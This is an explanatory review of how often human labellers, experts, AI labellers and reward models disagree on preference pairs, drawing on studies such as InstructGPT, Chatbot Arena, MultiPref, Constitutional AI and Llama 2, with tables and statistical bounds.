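*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives no rate of agreement between labellers and researchers after hiring. OpenAI screened candidates partly by comparing their rankings with the researchers' own, with a rough cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. For the final team of about 40, the paper reports only how often labellers agreed with one another, which was 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but not screened,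 had a higher rate of agreement with one another, at 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent.

Oddly, the labellers screened for agreement agreed with one another less than the unscreened labellers did. Perhaps the screening brought in more varied views, since it also selected people who could spot content that might upset different groups. Or the two groups may have done different work. The unscreened labellers produced no training data, and OpenAI's instructions put helpfulness first for training labels but truthfulness and harmlessness first for final evaluations. Either way, agreement among labellers is a poor substitute for agreement with experts. It was a sign of trouble that Ziegler's labellers also agreed with one another more than with the researchers.

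### Graduate students check the public's votes

Unlike these experts, those in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had to verify facts independently. They were graduate students at Berkeley who judged a random sample of battles that members of the public had already voted on. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked the answers against sources such as a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

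One set of battles compared GPT-4-Turbo with the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and another compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. It is unclear whether the 160 battles mentioned in the paper are the total or the number in each set. Several of the reported rates, such as 83.1 and 79.4 per cent, are possible with 160 votes but not with 80, so each set probably had 160 battles. The standard error of each rate would then be about three percentage points.

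The table gives disagreement rates for every study in which labellers and experts chose between two answers (all figures in per cent):

| Study | Experts | Pairs | Tie rule | Labeller with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, one kind of pair | Researchers | – | Dropped | 23 ± 2 | 27 ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training corpus | Researchers | – | Dropped | 27 ± 3 | – |
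| *WebGPT* | Researchers | About 100 | Half an agreement | 26 | – |
| Anthropic's chat data | Researchers | About 320 | Weakest preferences dropped | 37 | – |
| Chiang and colleagues, Llama-2-13B battles | Two graduate students | Probably 160 | Not stated | 27 and 22 | 10 |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | Two graduate students | Probably 160 | Not stated | 26 and 17 | 21 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that, on average, the public disagrees with experts 5 to 10 points more often than experts disagree with each other, mostly because voters make mistakes or overlook factual errors. The gap is about 14 points in the Llama battles but only about 1 point in the GPT-3.5 battles, where one of the students agreed with the public more often than with the other student.

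The formulas for independent errors give similar results. In the Llama battles, the students' disagreement rate of 10 per cent implies that each was wrong on about 5 per cent of pairs. The estimate for the public is about 22 per cent. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the estimates are 12 per cent for the students and 13 per cent for the public. Fact-checking seems to have made the students much more accurate than the public in the Llama battles but hardly any more accurate in the GPT-3.5 battles. Many of the "errors" in the GPT-3.5 battles may not be errors, since Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between students to questions with no single right answer.

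These agreement rates also look better than they are because the students preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 83 to 89 per cent of battles. Leaving ties aside, somebody who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo would have matched each student more often than the public did, in both sets. Voters couldn't have done this on purpose, because the models were anonymous. But agreement of 73 to 83 per cent is weak evidence that the public can spot the battles in which the weaker model gave the better answer.

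### Two crowd workers and two experts on every pair

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports the largest comparison, using the MultiPref dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, although Miranda and colleagues had assumed that labellers within a group don't vary.

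Each group gave only two labels per pair, so a split leaves no majority. Jha therefore focuses on the 2,885 pairs (27.6 per cent of the total) on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups' verdicts differed on 23.6 per cent of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and on the other 14.4 per cent one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

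To use the full dataset, one needs a rule for turning a split into a single label. Jha tried several:

| Rule when two labellers split | Pairs | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 10,461 | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 10,461 | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
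| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 10,461 | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 10,461 | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

The share of pairs on which crowd workers and experts chose opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent, although every row uses the same votes. If every split vote counts as a tie, the two groups can choose opposite winners only when both are unanimous. They did so on about 265 pairs, which is 9.2 per cent of 2,885 pairs or 2.5 per cent of 10,461.

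The highest figure is mostly a result of the last rule, which makes A the group's label if even one member votes for A. In MultiPref, though, answer B wins 1.78 times as often as answer A. If both experts and one crowd worker choose B and the other crowd worker chooses A, the result counts as a reversal, even though three of the four people agree.

Jha calls 9.2 per cent a floor because pairs on which each group is unanimous are probably easier than the rest. That seems right for how often the recorded labels would conflict, but it is less clear that the conflict comes from a difference between crowd workers and experts.

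Suppose that all four labellers come from one population, and that each chooses the more popular answer with a probability of two thirds, calls a tie with a probability of one sixth and chooses the other answer with a probability of one sixth. Two of them then agree with probability (2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2. If they are split into two groups at random, the results look much like those in MultiPref:

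| | One population | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers in a group disagree | 50% | 50.1% (experts) |
| Both groups are unanimous | 25% | 27.6% |
| Verdicts differ when both are unanimous | 20% | 23.6% |
| Opposite winners when both are unanimous | 10% | 9.2% |

The probabilities in this example were chosen to match the first row, and real pairs vary in difficulty, so the fit doesn't prove that crowd workers and experts have the same standards. But it does mean that most of the reversals could be due to which four people saw the pair. Testing this would require two more experts to label each comparison, so that their labels could be checked against those of the first two.

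Jha compared MT-Bench's authors with its recruited experts on 246 pairs where each group was unanimous. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5 per cent of these pairs, almost the same rate as crowd workers and experts on MultiPref. The two datasets used different questions and models, but the result fits the idea that a reversal rate of about 9 per cent is normal for any two small groups of people.

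### Why the ranking stayed the same

The six models in MultiPref rank in the same order whether crowd workers or experts supply the labels, and so do the six models in MT-Bench. A reversed label that helps a model on one pair can cancel one that hurts it on another, so the model's average changes much less than the individual labels do.

Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates slightly, by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If each model appears in about 3,500 pairs, random variation in who labelled which pairs would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point. So crowd workers and experts seem to favour slightly different models, even if most of their disagreements on individual pairs are due to chance.

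The ranking stayed the same partly because some models were far apart. The gaps between neighbouring models ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points, and Jha estimates that the closest two had a 38 per cent chance of swapping places. With more models in the same range, the gaps shrink, and Jha puts the chance of at least one change in the ranking at 86 per cent for ten models and nearly 100 per cent for twenty.

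Those exact probabilities are somewhat doubtful. The calculation gives a 28 per cent chance that a ranking of six evenly spaced models will change, and Jha cites as support that resampling the real data also gives 28 per cent. But the real models aren't evenly spaced, and the closest two supposedly had a 38 per cent chance of swapping. Any swap changes the ranking, so the ranking's chance of changing should be at least that high. The match is probably a coincidence. A crowded ranking is still more fragile than one with six models.

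Jha also suspects that reward models are more exposed than rankings, because they learn from individual labels, but didn't test this.

### AI labellers side slightly more with the crowd

Jha had three open-weight models label a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, in both orders, on the same five-point scale as the people. On pairs where a model's verdict didn't depend on the order, all three agreed more with crowd workers than with experts:

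| AI labeller | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Difference (95% interval), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

The evidence is weaker than this table suggests. The main measure Jha committed to in advance also includes the pairs on which order mattered. On that measure the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the three models the interval reaches zero. An earlier run of the second model, with half as many pairs, also showed no clear difference. Still, the differences are in the same direction for all three models on both measures.

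Nobody knows why the models lean toward the crowd. Jha withdrew one explanation, that the lean is just a side effect of inconsistent labels. The lean should then be strongest in the models with the most consistent verdicts, and Jha found the opposite. With three models and overlapping intervals, though, that result could easily be chance. Another possible explanation is that companies trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha couldn't check this without knowing what was in the training data.

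Small changes in procedure matter more than the choice between crowd workers and experts. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the models' verdicts on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When one model answered with only a digit instead of a short structured record, it gave the same verdict only 47 per cent of the time.

AI labellers can still match experts better than crowd workers do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared both with the human coders of 14 published papers, on text-labelling tasks rather than preference pairs. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.329 and the crowd workers 0.199, and the models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers.

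### What an expert label is worth

An expert who makes mistakes will disagree even with a perfect labeller. If OpenAI's researchers were each wrong on about 16 per cent of summary pairs, their own errors would account for a large part of the labellers' 27 per cent disagreement rate.

Some of the disagreement arises because people don't always agree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response both times in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. These were ordinary participants and the sample is tiny, but the figure gives some idea of how reliable a single label can be. If errors are independent, it implies that a person departs from their own usual preference about 20 per cent of the time, so even a labeller who knew that preference perfectly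 would disagree with about one in five of the person's labels.

Expert labels become more useful when the experts do something that the labellers didn't. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65 to 80 per cent of summary pairs when they worked alone, depending on the difficulty, but on about 95 per cent of pairs they had discussed. Some of that increase may have come from one researcher persuading another, though discussion also lets people point out details that others missed. The Berkeley students' fact-checking is another example. Their labels were most consistent in the battles with the weaker model.

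Discussion can't settle every disagreement, because experts may want different things. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers argue that disagreement between experts can reflect real differences in professional judgement, so there may be no single standard to recover. The experts also seem to have trouble explaining their own standards. When Lin and colleagues edited a language model to imitate each expert, adding the expert's written criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote those criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have described how they thought they ought to score.

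A dataset must keep each person's label for researchers to investigate whether a given expert label reflects a mistake, a taste or a standard that other experts share. Few do. Jha tried four datasets and could use only two, because PRISM has a single participant in each conversation and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

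## How often do AI labellers disagree with people, and does a written constitution help?

AI labellers disagree with human preference labels about as often as people disagree with one another. In the experiments below, the rate runs from 22 per cent, on summaries that people found easy to tell apart, to about 44 per cent, on chat answers from two closely matched models. A constitution, a list of written principles that some AI labellers apply, can steer labels towards what a developer wants, but there is little evidence that it brings them closer to human labels.

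### How a language model labels a pair

Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Their labeller was PaLM 2, a Google model that could follow instructions but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The prompt first explains the task, and some versions then show a few solved examples. It then gives the Reddit post or conversation and two candidate answers, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=" for the model to complete.

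A language model continues a text by giving every possible next word a probability. Lee and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and ignored the rest. If these are p₁ and p₂, the labeller's preference for the first answer is

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

In some runs, Lee and colleagues first had PaLM 2 write an explanation of which answer was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt and asked for the verdict in the same way as before.

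Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair twice, reversed the order the second time and averaged the results. Suppose PaLM 2 gives answer A a probability of 90 per cent when A comes first and 30 per cent when A comes second. The average is 60 per cent, so A gets the label even though the second run favoured B. Zheng and colleagues recorded such contradictions as ties. Averaging produces a winner, which suits training data, but when the two runs disagree, the label depends only on which run had the stronger preference.

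The reward model trains on the averaged probability. But to measure agreement with people, Lee and colleagues rounded it to a binary choice, so a preference of 51 per cent counted as much as one of 99 per cent.

### What changed PaLM 2's agreement with people

Lee and colleagues tested the labeller on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each of three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. The "base" preamble essentially asked which answer was better, while the "detailed" one resembled the instructions that human labellers get. The table gives disagreement rates for the main prompts (all figures in per cent):

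| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.9 | 32.2 | 30.6 |
| Base, two examples | 24.3 | 33.2 | **27.9** |
| Base, reasoning | 22.5 | **30.9** | 29.4 |
| Detailed | 22.6 | 32.4 | 29.9 |
| Detailed, two examples | 23.7 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| Detailed, reasoning | **22.0** | 32.2 | 29.9 |

Other papers quote the lowest rates, shown in bold. These rates slightly understate disagreement, because Lee and colleagues picked the best prompt for each task on the same pairs they used to report the result. With samples of this size, chance alone can move each rate by about 1.5 points either way, and most differences between prompts are no larger than that.

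The summarisation figure isn't comparable with the other two. OpenAI's labellers had rated each pair of summaries on a nine-point scale, and Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs given one of the two lowest or two highest ratings. They didn't filter the chat pairs this way. Some of the gap between 22 per cent and about 30 per cent may therefore come from selecting summary pairs that were easier to judge.

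The filter also weakens Lee and colleagues' comparison with people. They note that PaLM 2's 78 per cent agreement compares well with the 73 to 77 per cent that Stiennon and colleagues reported for humans, but the human figures include pairs on which the labeller had only a mild preference. People would presumably also agree more often on high-confidence pairs. OpenAI's most proficient labellers disagreed with its researchers on only about 15 per cent of the easiest comparisons.

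Examples in the prompt helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples raised disagreement to 30.2 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspected that they had chosen poor examples, so they tried ten different examples, one at a time, but none beat the prompt without examples. Perhaps PaLM 2 could already judge summaries well enough without examples but needed them to judge harmlessness. Having the model reason several times and averaging its verdicts also increased disagreement.

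Model size mattered far more than wording. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 on the summaries, and counted how often each model chose the same position after the answers had swapped places. The last column is an estimate of the disagreement on all other pairs, if the labels were no better than coin-flips whenever a model stuck to one position:

| Model | Disagreement | Same position chosen twice | Estimated disagreement on other pairs |
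|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 22.0% | 18% | 16% |
| PaLM 2 S | 26.2% | 21% | 20% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 37.3% | 56% | 21% |

On this estimate, the smallest model was almost as good as the middle one when it responded to the content of the summaries, but it did so on fewer than half the pairs. The averaged probabilities probably carry some information even when the two verdicts conflict, so the last column is likely to be a little too low, especially for the smallest model.

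The direction of the bias also differed between models. When the largest model chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first answer 94 per cent of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second 91 and 99 per cent of the time. A developer can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, so has to run both orders.

### GPT-4 on Meta's pairs and on UltraFeedback

A stronger model doesn't guarantee a lower disagreement rate. The highest disagreement in Gao and colleagues' compilation is between GPT-4 and Meta's labellers, on preference pairs that Meta collected to train its Llama 2 chat models. They disagreed on 41.4 per cent of helpfulness pairs and 41.9 per cent of safety pairs. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, these rates give a kappa of about 0.17, which is close to guessing.

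GPT-4's prompt was a one-line request to choose the best answer, with no guidance on how Meta wanted its labellers to weigh one quality against another. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Meta's own reward models were trained on more than a million such labels and still disagreed with the labellers on more than a third of the pairs. Much of the disagreement must come from the pairs or the labels.

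Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, gave GPT-4 much fuller instructions. GPT-4 rated four answers to the same prompt side by side, from 1 to 5, on how well each followed instructions and on its truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A written standard described what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to give its reasons. The resulting public dataset contains ratings of 255,864 answers, which developers can turn into about 340,000 preference pairs.

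Three students and GPT-4 compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 disagreed with a single student 40.3 per cent of the time on average. This is a better result than the similar rate on Meta's pairs, because with ties as a third option, random labels would disagree 67 per cent of the time. The kappa is about 0.40.

The students disagreed with one another on 41.9 to 45.3 per cent of pairs, averaging 43.9 per cent. (Cui and colleagues report slightly higher average agreement for each student because they include agreement with GPT-4.) So GPT-4 matched an individual student slightly more often than another student did. It disagreed with the majority of the three students less often, on 31.4 per cent of pairs. As with OpenAI's summaries, this drop suggests that people shared a view on many pairs, which GPT-4 partly captured.

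This check tests the dataset only indirectly. Of the 400 pairs, 100 came from UltraFeedback and the other 300 from test sets for chatbots. Developers who train on UltraFeedback use its ratings, and the check provides little evidence of how reliable those ratings are on their own.

Cui and colleagues also compared overall results, on which GPT-4 and the students appeared to agree more closely than on individual labels. Averaged over three test sets, their trained model won 67.3 per cent of the time according to GPT-4 and 64.3 per cent according to the students' majority. But errors on the separate sets largely cancelled in the average, as GPT-4's figure was 11 points below the students' on one set and nearly 15 points above it on another.

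On questions about coding, mathematics and logic, GPT-4 seems to have been less accurate than the students. It called fewer ties than they did and gave the trained model more losses. Cui and colleagues then asked an expert to work out the right answers. The expert's results were 42.1 per cent wins, 26.3 per cent ties and 31.6 per cent losses, close to the students' verdicts. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 19 questions, so they are weak evidence about how often GPT-4 was wrong.

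### How a constitution turns into labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that the compilation's "Constitutional AI" rows are named after. Anthropic wanted to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, and to do so without human labels for harm. The constitution replaced only those labels. The training data combined 182,831 harmlessness pairs labelled by a language model with 135,296 helpfulness pairs labelled by people.

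For each harmlessness pair, a program drew one of 16 principles at random. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Another adds a warning against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The labeller's prompt contained some solved examples, followed by the conversation, the principle and the two responses as options (A) and (B) in the same format. The label was the relative probability the labeller assigned to the two options, as in Lee and colleagues' later method.

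Because the principle is drawn at random, the constitution doesn't assign one fixed label to a pair. Suppose somebody asks an offensive question, and one reply refuses in four words while the other explains what is wrong with the question. A principle about harm alone might favour the refusal, while one that also mentions helpfulness might favour the explanation. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles made the reward model more robust than using a single principle, although they judged this by inspection.

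Keeping the probabilities also worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1, probably because they were fairly well calibrated. When the labeller gave an option 60 per cent, that option was right about 60 per cent of the time and wrong about 40 per cent of the time. A study that rounds these labels and counts every mismatch as noise loses the information that the pair was close.

The labeller's probabilities were poorly calibrated when it reasoned first, because the reasoning usually committed it to one option and pushed them close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60 per cent corresponds to a reward score only 0.4 points higher for the preferred response, so even a confident mistake by the labeller had a limited effect.

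### Bai and colleagues' accuracy test

Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked themselves. On the 221 older comparisons, models reached "well over 90%" accuracy, so they disagreed with the researchers less than 10 per cent of the time. The other 217 were harder and focused on subtle harms, including cases where a helpful and harmless reply should beat an evasive one. The paper charts the results for the full set and describes them in words. Reasoning improved accuracy considerably, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

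The disagreement rate of under 10 per cent and PaLM 2's 28 per cent on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs come from very different tests. In the first test, the researchers wrote each pair so that one response would be better, whereas a model wrote both responses in the crowd workers' pairs, and they could be equally good or equally bad. Anthropic also supplied both the principles and the reference labels for the first test. Its result suggests that a model can apply Anthropic's idea of harmlessness to clear cases.

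Bai and colleagues were trying to get away from the older crowd labels, so agreement with them would have been an odd goal for this constitution. Anthropic had asked those workers only to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded refusals like "I can't answer that". A labeller that followed the constitution should disagree with the workers whenever they had preferred a refusal to a thoughtful reply.

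### A replication that fell below chance

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, rebuilt Anthropic's labelling method with LLaMA, an open model from Meta, using the same 16 principles. They trained reward models on the AI labels and tested them against human labels on Anthropic's pairs. On harmlessness, the reward model disagreed with people 64.4 per cent of the time when a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA supplied the training labels and 54.3 per cent when a 30-billion-parameter one did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

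These rates describe reward models and may differ from the rates for the AI labels themselves, which Yang and colleagues don't report. They are the nearest available comparison with PaLM 2 on harmlessness:

| AI labeller | Guidance | Source of the verdicts | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | Base question | The labeller | 30.6% |
| PaLM 2 L | Base question, two examples | The labeller | 27.9% |
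| LLaMA 7B | 16 principles | Reward model trained on its labels | 64.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 16 principles, examples | Reward model trained on its labels | 59.4% |
| LLaMA 30B | 16 principles | Reward model trained on its labels | 54.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 16 principles, examples | Reward model trained on its labels | 43.0% |

The reward model disagreed with people 64.4 per cent of the time. Random mistakes can't push disagreement that far above 50 per cent, so the model had learned a real difference between the responses but favoured the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may respond to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. Several principles also ask for helpfulness, which could also explain the result, because a helpful reply to a dangerous request is often the harmful one. The reward model's preferences were very weak, though.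 On average, it gave the response that people preferred a probability of 49.2 per cent.

The same two models did much better on helpfulness, where the prompt was a single sentence asking for the more helpful response. The smaller labeller disagreed with people 39.4 per cent of the time and the larger one 33.8 per cent. So they could compare responses reasonably well, and the failure was specific to harmlessness.

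These results don't show that constitutions make labels worse. Anthropic's labeller was larger and was always given solved examples, which Yang and colleagues left out of their main experiment so that every method they compared would work without them. When they restored Anthropic's examples, a reward model trained on the larger model's labels did better than chance. Examples also helped PaLM 2 on harmlessness, but not on its other two tasks. For harmlessness at least, a few solved examples seem to help a model more than a general principle does.

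In their own method, Yang and colleagues had LLaMA write one response after a cue such as "harmless response" and the other after "harmful response". They labelled the first as better without checking it or asking the model to compare the two. Reward models trained on these pairs disagreed with people on 47.6 per cent of harmlessness pairs for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 44.1 per cent for the larger one. The smaller model was evidently better at writing a bad answer on request than at recognising one.

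### Whether the constitution itself makes a difference

Neither Bai and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran the same labeller on the same pairs with and without its constitution. The "Constitutional AI" figures in Gao and colleagues' compilation can't provide that comparison either, because none of them involved a constitution.

The best controlled evidence on written guidance comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested two preambles. Without examples or reasoning, the detailed preamble reduced disagreement by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, but increased it by 0.2 on helpfulness. These effects are small, although rating instructions are not the same as a list of ethical principles.

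One would expect a small effect here. Written rules can bring an AI labeller closer to people only if the people were following the same rules, and Anthropic largely let its crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. A fairer test would be to give people and models the same constitution, have them label the same pairs separately, and compare their labels with those from people and models who had never seen it.

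### AI graders that share one specification

A constitution might make models agree more with one another, even if it doesn't make them agree more with people. In several 2026 papers, different models graded the same material under the same instructions. They graded single responses rather than preference pairs, so their disagreement rates are only a rough guide to how often models would disagree when given the same constitution.

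*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when not to act. GPT-5.4 graded the agents' responses, then Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 regraded about 520 responses from each of three agents using the same prompt. They disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 3.1 to 8.1 per cent of verdicts. On 277 responses that people also graded, the rate of disagreement with the human majority was 2.9 per cent for GPT-5.4, 5.8 per cent for GLM-5 and 12.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

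Graders agreed much less in *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants offer useful help that the user didn't ask for. Judges from other companies disagreed with GPT-5.4 on roughly 35 to 40 per cent of verdicts. On one part of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the next best model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, was the judge. Its lead was 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

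The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes more from the questions than from the models. Whether an agent went ahead with an action is mostly a factual question, but deciding whether an unrequested suggestion was welcome takes judgement, and models given the same prompt can still judge this differently. The principles in Anthropic's constitution use words like "wise" and "thoughtful", so applying them is more like judging whether a suggestion was welcome.

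The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) compares verdicts from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 110 prompts under two versions of the instructions, one more conservative than the other. The models disagreed on 12.7 per cent of prompts under the conservative version and 4.5 per cent under the other. GPT-5's own verdict differed between the two versions on 10.0 per cent of prompts. The sample is small, and the 12.7 per cent amounts to only 14 prompts.

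Agreement among models is also poor evidence that they are right. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of safety in models that read images as well as text, GPT-5 agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.82 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper treats the agreement between models as further support for using GPT-5 as the judge. But all the graders had the same criteria, so GPT-5 may have agreed more with the other models either because the models applied the criteria more consistently or because they shared habits that people don't have, and these figures can't show which.

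Pooling judges helps little if they share such habits. *CultureConverse* (2026), which scores long conversations about East and Southeast Asian cultures, tested all 165 combinations of three judges from a set of eleven. The best trio had an average error of 0.540 points, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5 mini alone. But the trio's score was within one point of the human consensus in 86.4 per cent of cases, compared with 90.1 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

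### Newer models on chat votes

If disagreement came mainly from weak models, it should have fallen sharply since 2023. On chat it hasn't. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and the much smaller, older GPT-4o-mini judge votes from Chatbot Arena in which Claude Opus 4 faced one of three other models. They report how often each judge picked Claude when the voter did (the sensitivity, q₁) and how often it picked the opponent when the voter did not pick Claude (the specificity, q₀). If voters chose Claude in a share θ of battles, the disagreement rate is

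θ(1 − q₁) + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

This gives the following rates:

| Claude Opus 4 against | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44% | 44% |

Each rate is based on only 40 to 50 votes and could easily be 14 points off, so the differences between individual rows mean little. Across all rows, GPT-5.2 disagreed with voters about 38 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 36 per cent, so there is no sign that the stronger model was closer to the voters. Both rates may be somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues counted every vote that wasn't for Claude as a vote against it. If the sample included ties, the judge could match them only by choosing Claude's opponent.

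GPT-4 disagreed with Arena voters in 2023 only 13 per cent of the time with ties dropped, and an estimated 27 per cent or so with forced choice. The 2023 votes included many battles between a strong model and a weak one, where the better answer is easier to spot. In the newer votes, Claude won between 45 and 52 per cent of battles, so its opponents were about as good as it was. The lower disagreement in 2023 therefore doesn't show that AI judges have since got worse.

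MT-Bench allows a better comparison over time because its answers haven't changed. GPT-4 disagreed with people on 15 per cent of untied pairs in 2023. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both came within a percentage point of that rate. Claude was far better than Llama at finding the correct answer on JudgeBench, but this greater ability seems to have hardly helped it predict people's preferences.

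### How low could the rate go?

Human variation sets a limit that no labeller can beat. Suppose that a share p of people would choose the more popular answer in a pair. Two random people then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The best that any labeller can do is to pick the popular answer every time, and it will still disagree with a random person with probability 1 − p. Because p lies between one half and one,

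1 − p ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ 2(1 − p)

This means that, averaged over a dataset, the lowest possible disagreement rate is between half and all of the rate at which people disagree with one another. The same bounds hold when labellers can also answer "tie". The limit is close to half the human rate when people share a clear preference and occasionally slip, and rises to the full rate when they choose at random between equally good answers.

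| Pairs | People with one another | Lowest possible rate | AI labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties dropped | 19% | 9.5–19% | 15% (GPT-4) |
| Reddit summaries | 28% | 14–28% | 22% (PaLM 2, high-confidence pairs) |
| Anthropic's chat pairs | 37% | 18.5–37% | 30.9% (PaLM 2, helpfulness) |
| UltraFeedback's check, ties counted | 44% | 22–44% | 40% (GPT-4) |

The human rate for Anthropic's pairs compares crowd workers with researchers, so using it here assumes that the two groups have similar tastes. The summary pairs that PaLM 2 labelled were high-confidence ones, on which people would disagree less, so the limit for PaLM 2 is lower than the table shows, and its disagreement rate may well have been above that limit.

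Every AI labeller in the table disagreed with people less often than people disagreed with one another. This doesn't establish whether a labeller can still improve, though researchers sometimes take it to mean that a model has reached human level and has nothing left to gain. Given the bounds, a labeller that always picked the popular answer might do almost twice as well as a typical person, but the same rates are also consistent with a labeller that is already at its limit. Only repeated labels on the same pairs can narrow this range, and most datasets have just one label per pair.

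Chat models of very different ability disagree with people at almost the same rate on MT-Bench, which suggests that these labellers are near the limit on that benchmark. They may also all miss the same human preferences, for instance because they learned from similar data.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests what such a shared difference looks like in longer work. People submitted their own data and compared complete reports from two AI agents without knowing which model had written which. Three AI judges then compared 500 of the same pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0 per cent more often than the judges did on average, and the longer report 11.3 per cent more often. The judges tended to prefer reports whose agents had used more tools and produced more files, and their explanations stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support.

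Some of these users may have missed errors that the judges caught. But each user had asked the question and knew what the report was for, so a preference for more charts could be sound. If better models check numbers more thoroughly while people keep choosing the fuller report, disagreement could rise even as the judges improve.

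## How often do reward models disagree with human labels?

Reward models, which score each answer, disagree with human labels on roughly 20 to 37 per cent of pairs of answers that resemble their training data. On unfamiliar data, the rate can exceed 50 per cent.

Developers test a reward model on labelled pairs that they kept out of its training. They have the model score both answers in each pair and count how often the human-preferred answer gets the higher score:

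held-out accuracy = pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected) / all held-out pairs

The disagreement rate is 100 per cent minus this figure. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 5 points.

Each held-out pair usually has one label, from someone in the same group as the training labellers who follows the same instructions. Held-out accuracy therefore measures how well a reward model predicts its labellers' choices, including their mistakes, rather than how often it agrees with experts.

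### Meta's reward models on six sets of labels

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two aims can conflict. They tested both on six sets of human labels, along with two public reward models. The table gives disagreement rates (all figures in per cent):

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness | OpenAI summaries | Stanford Reddit pairs |
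|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 36.8 | 37.2 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
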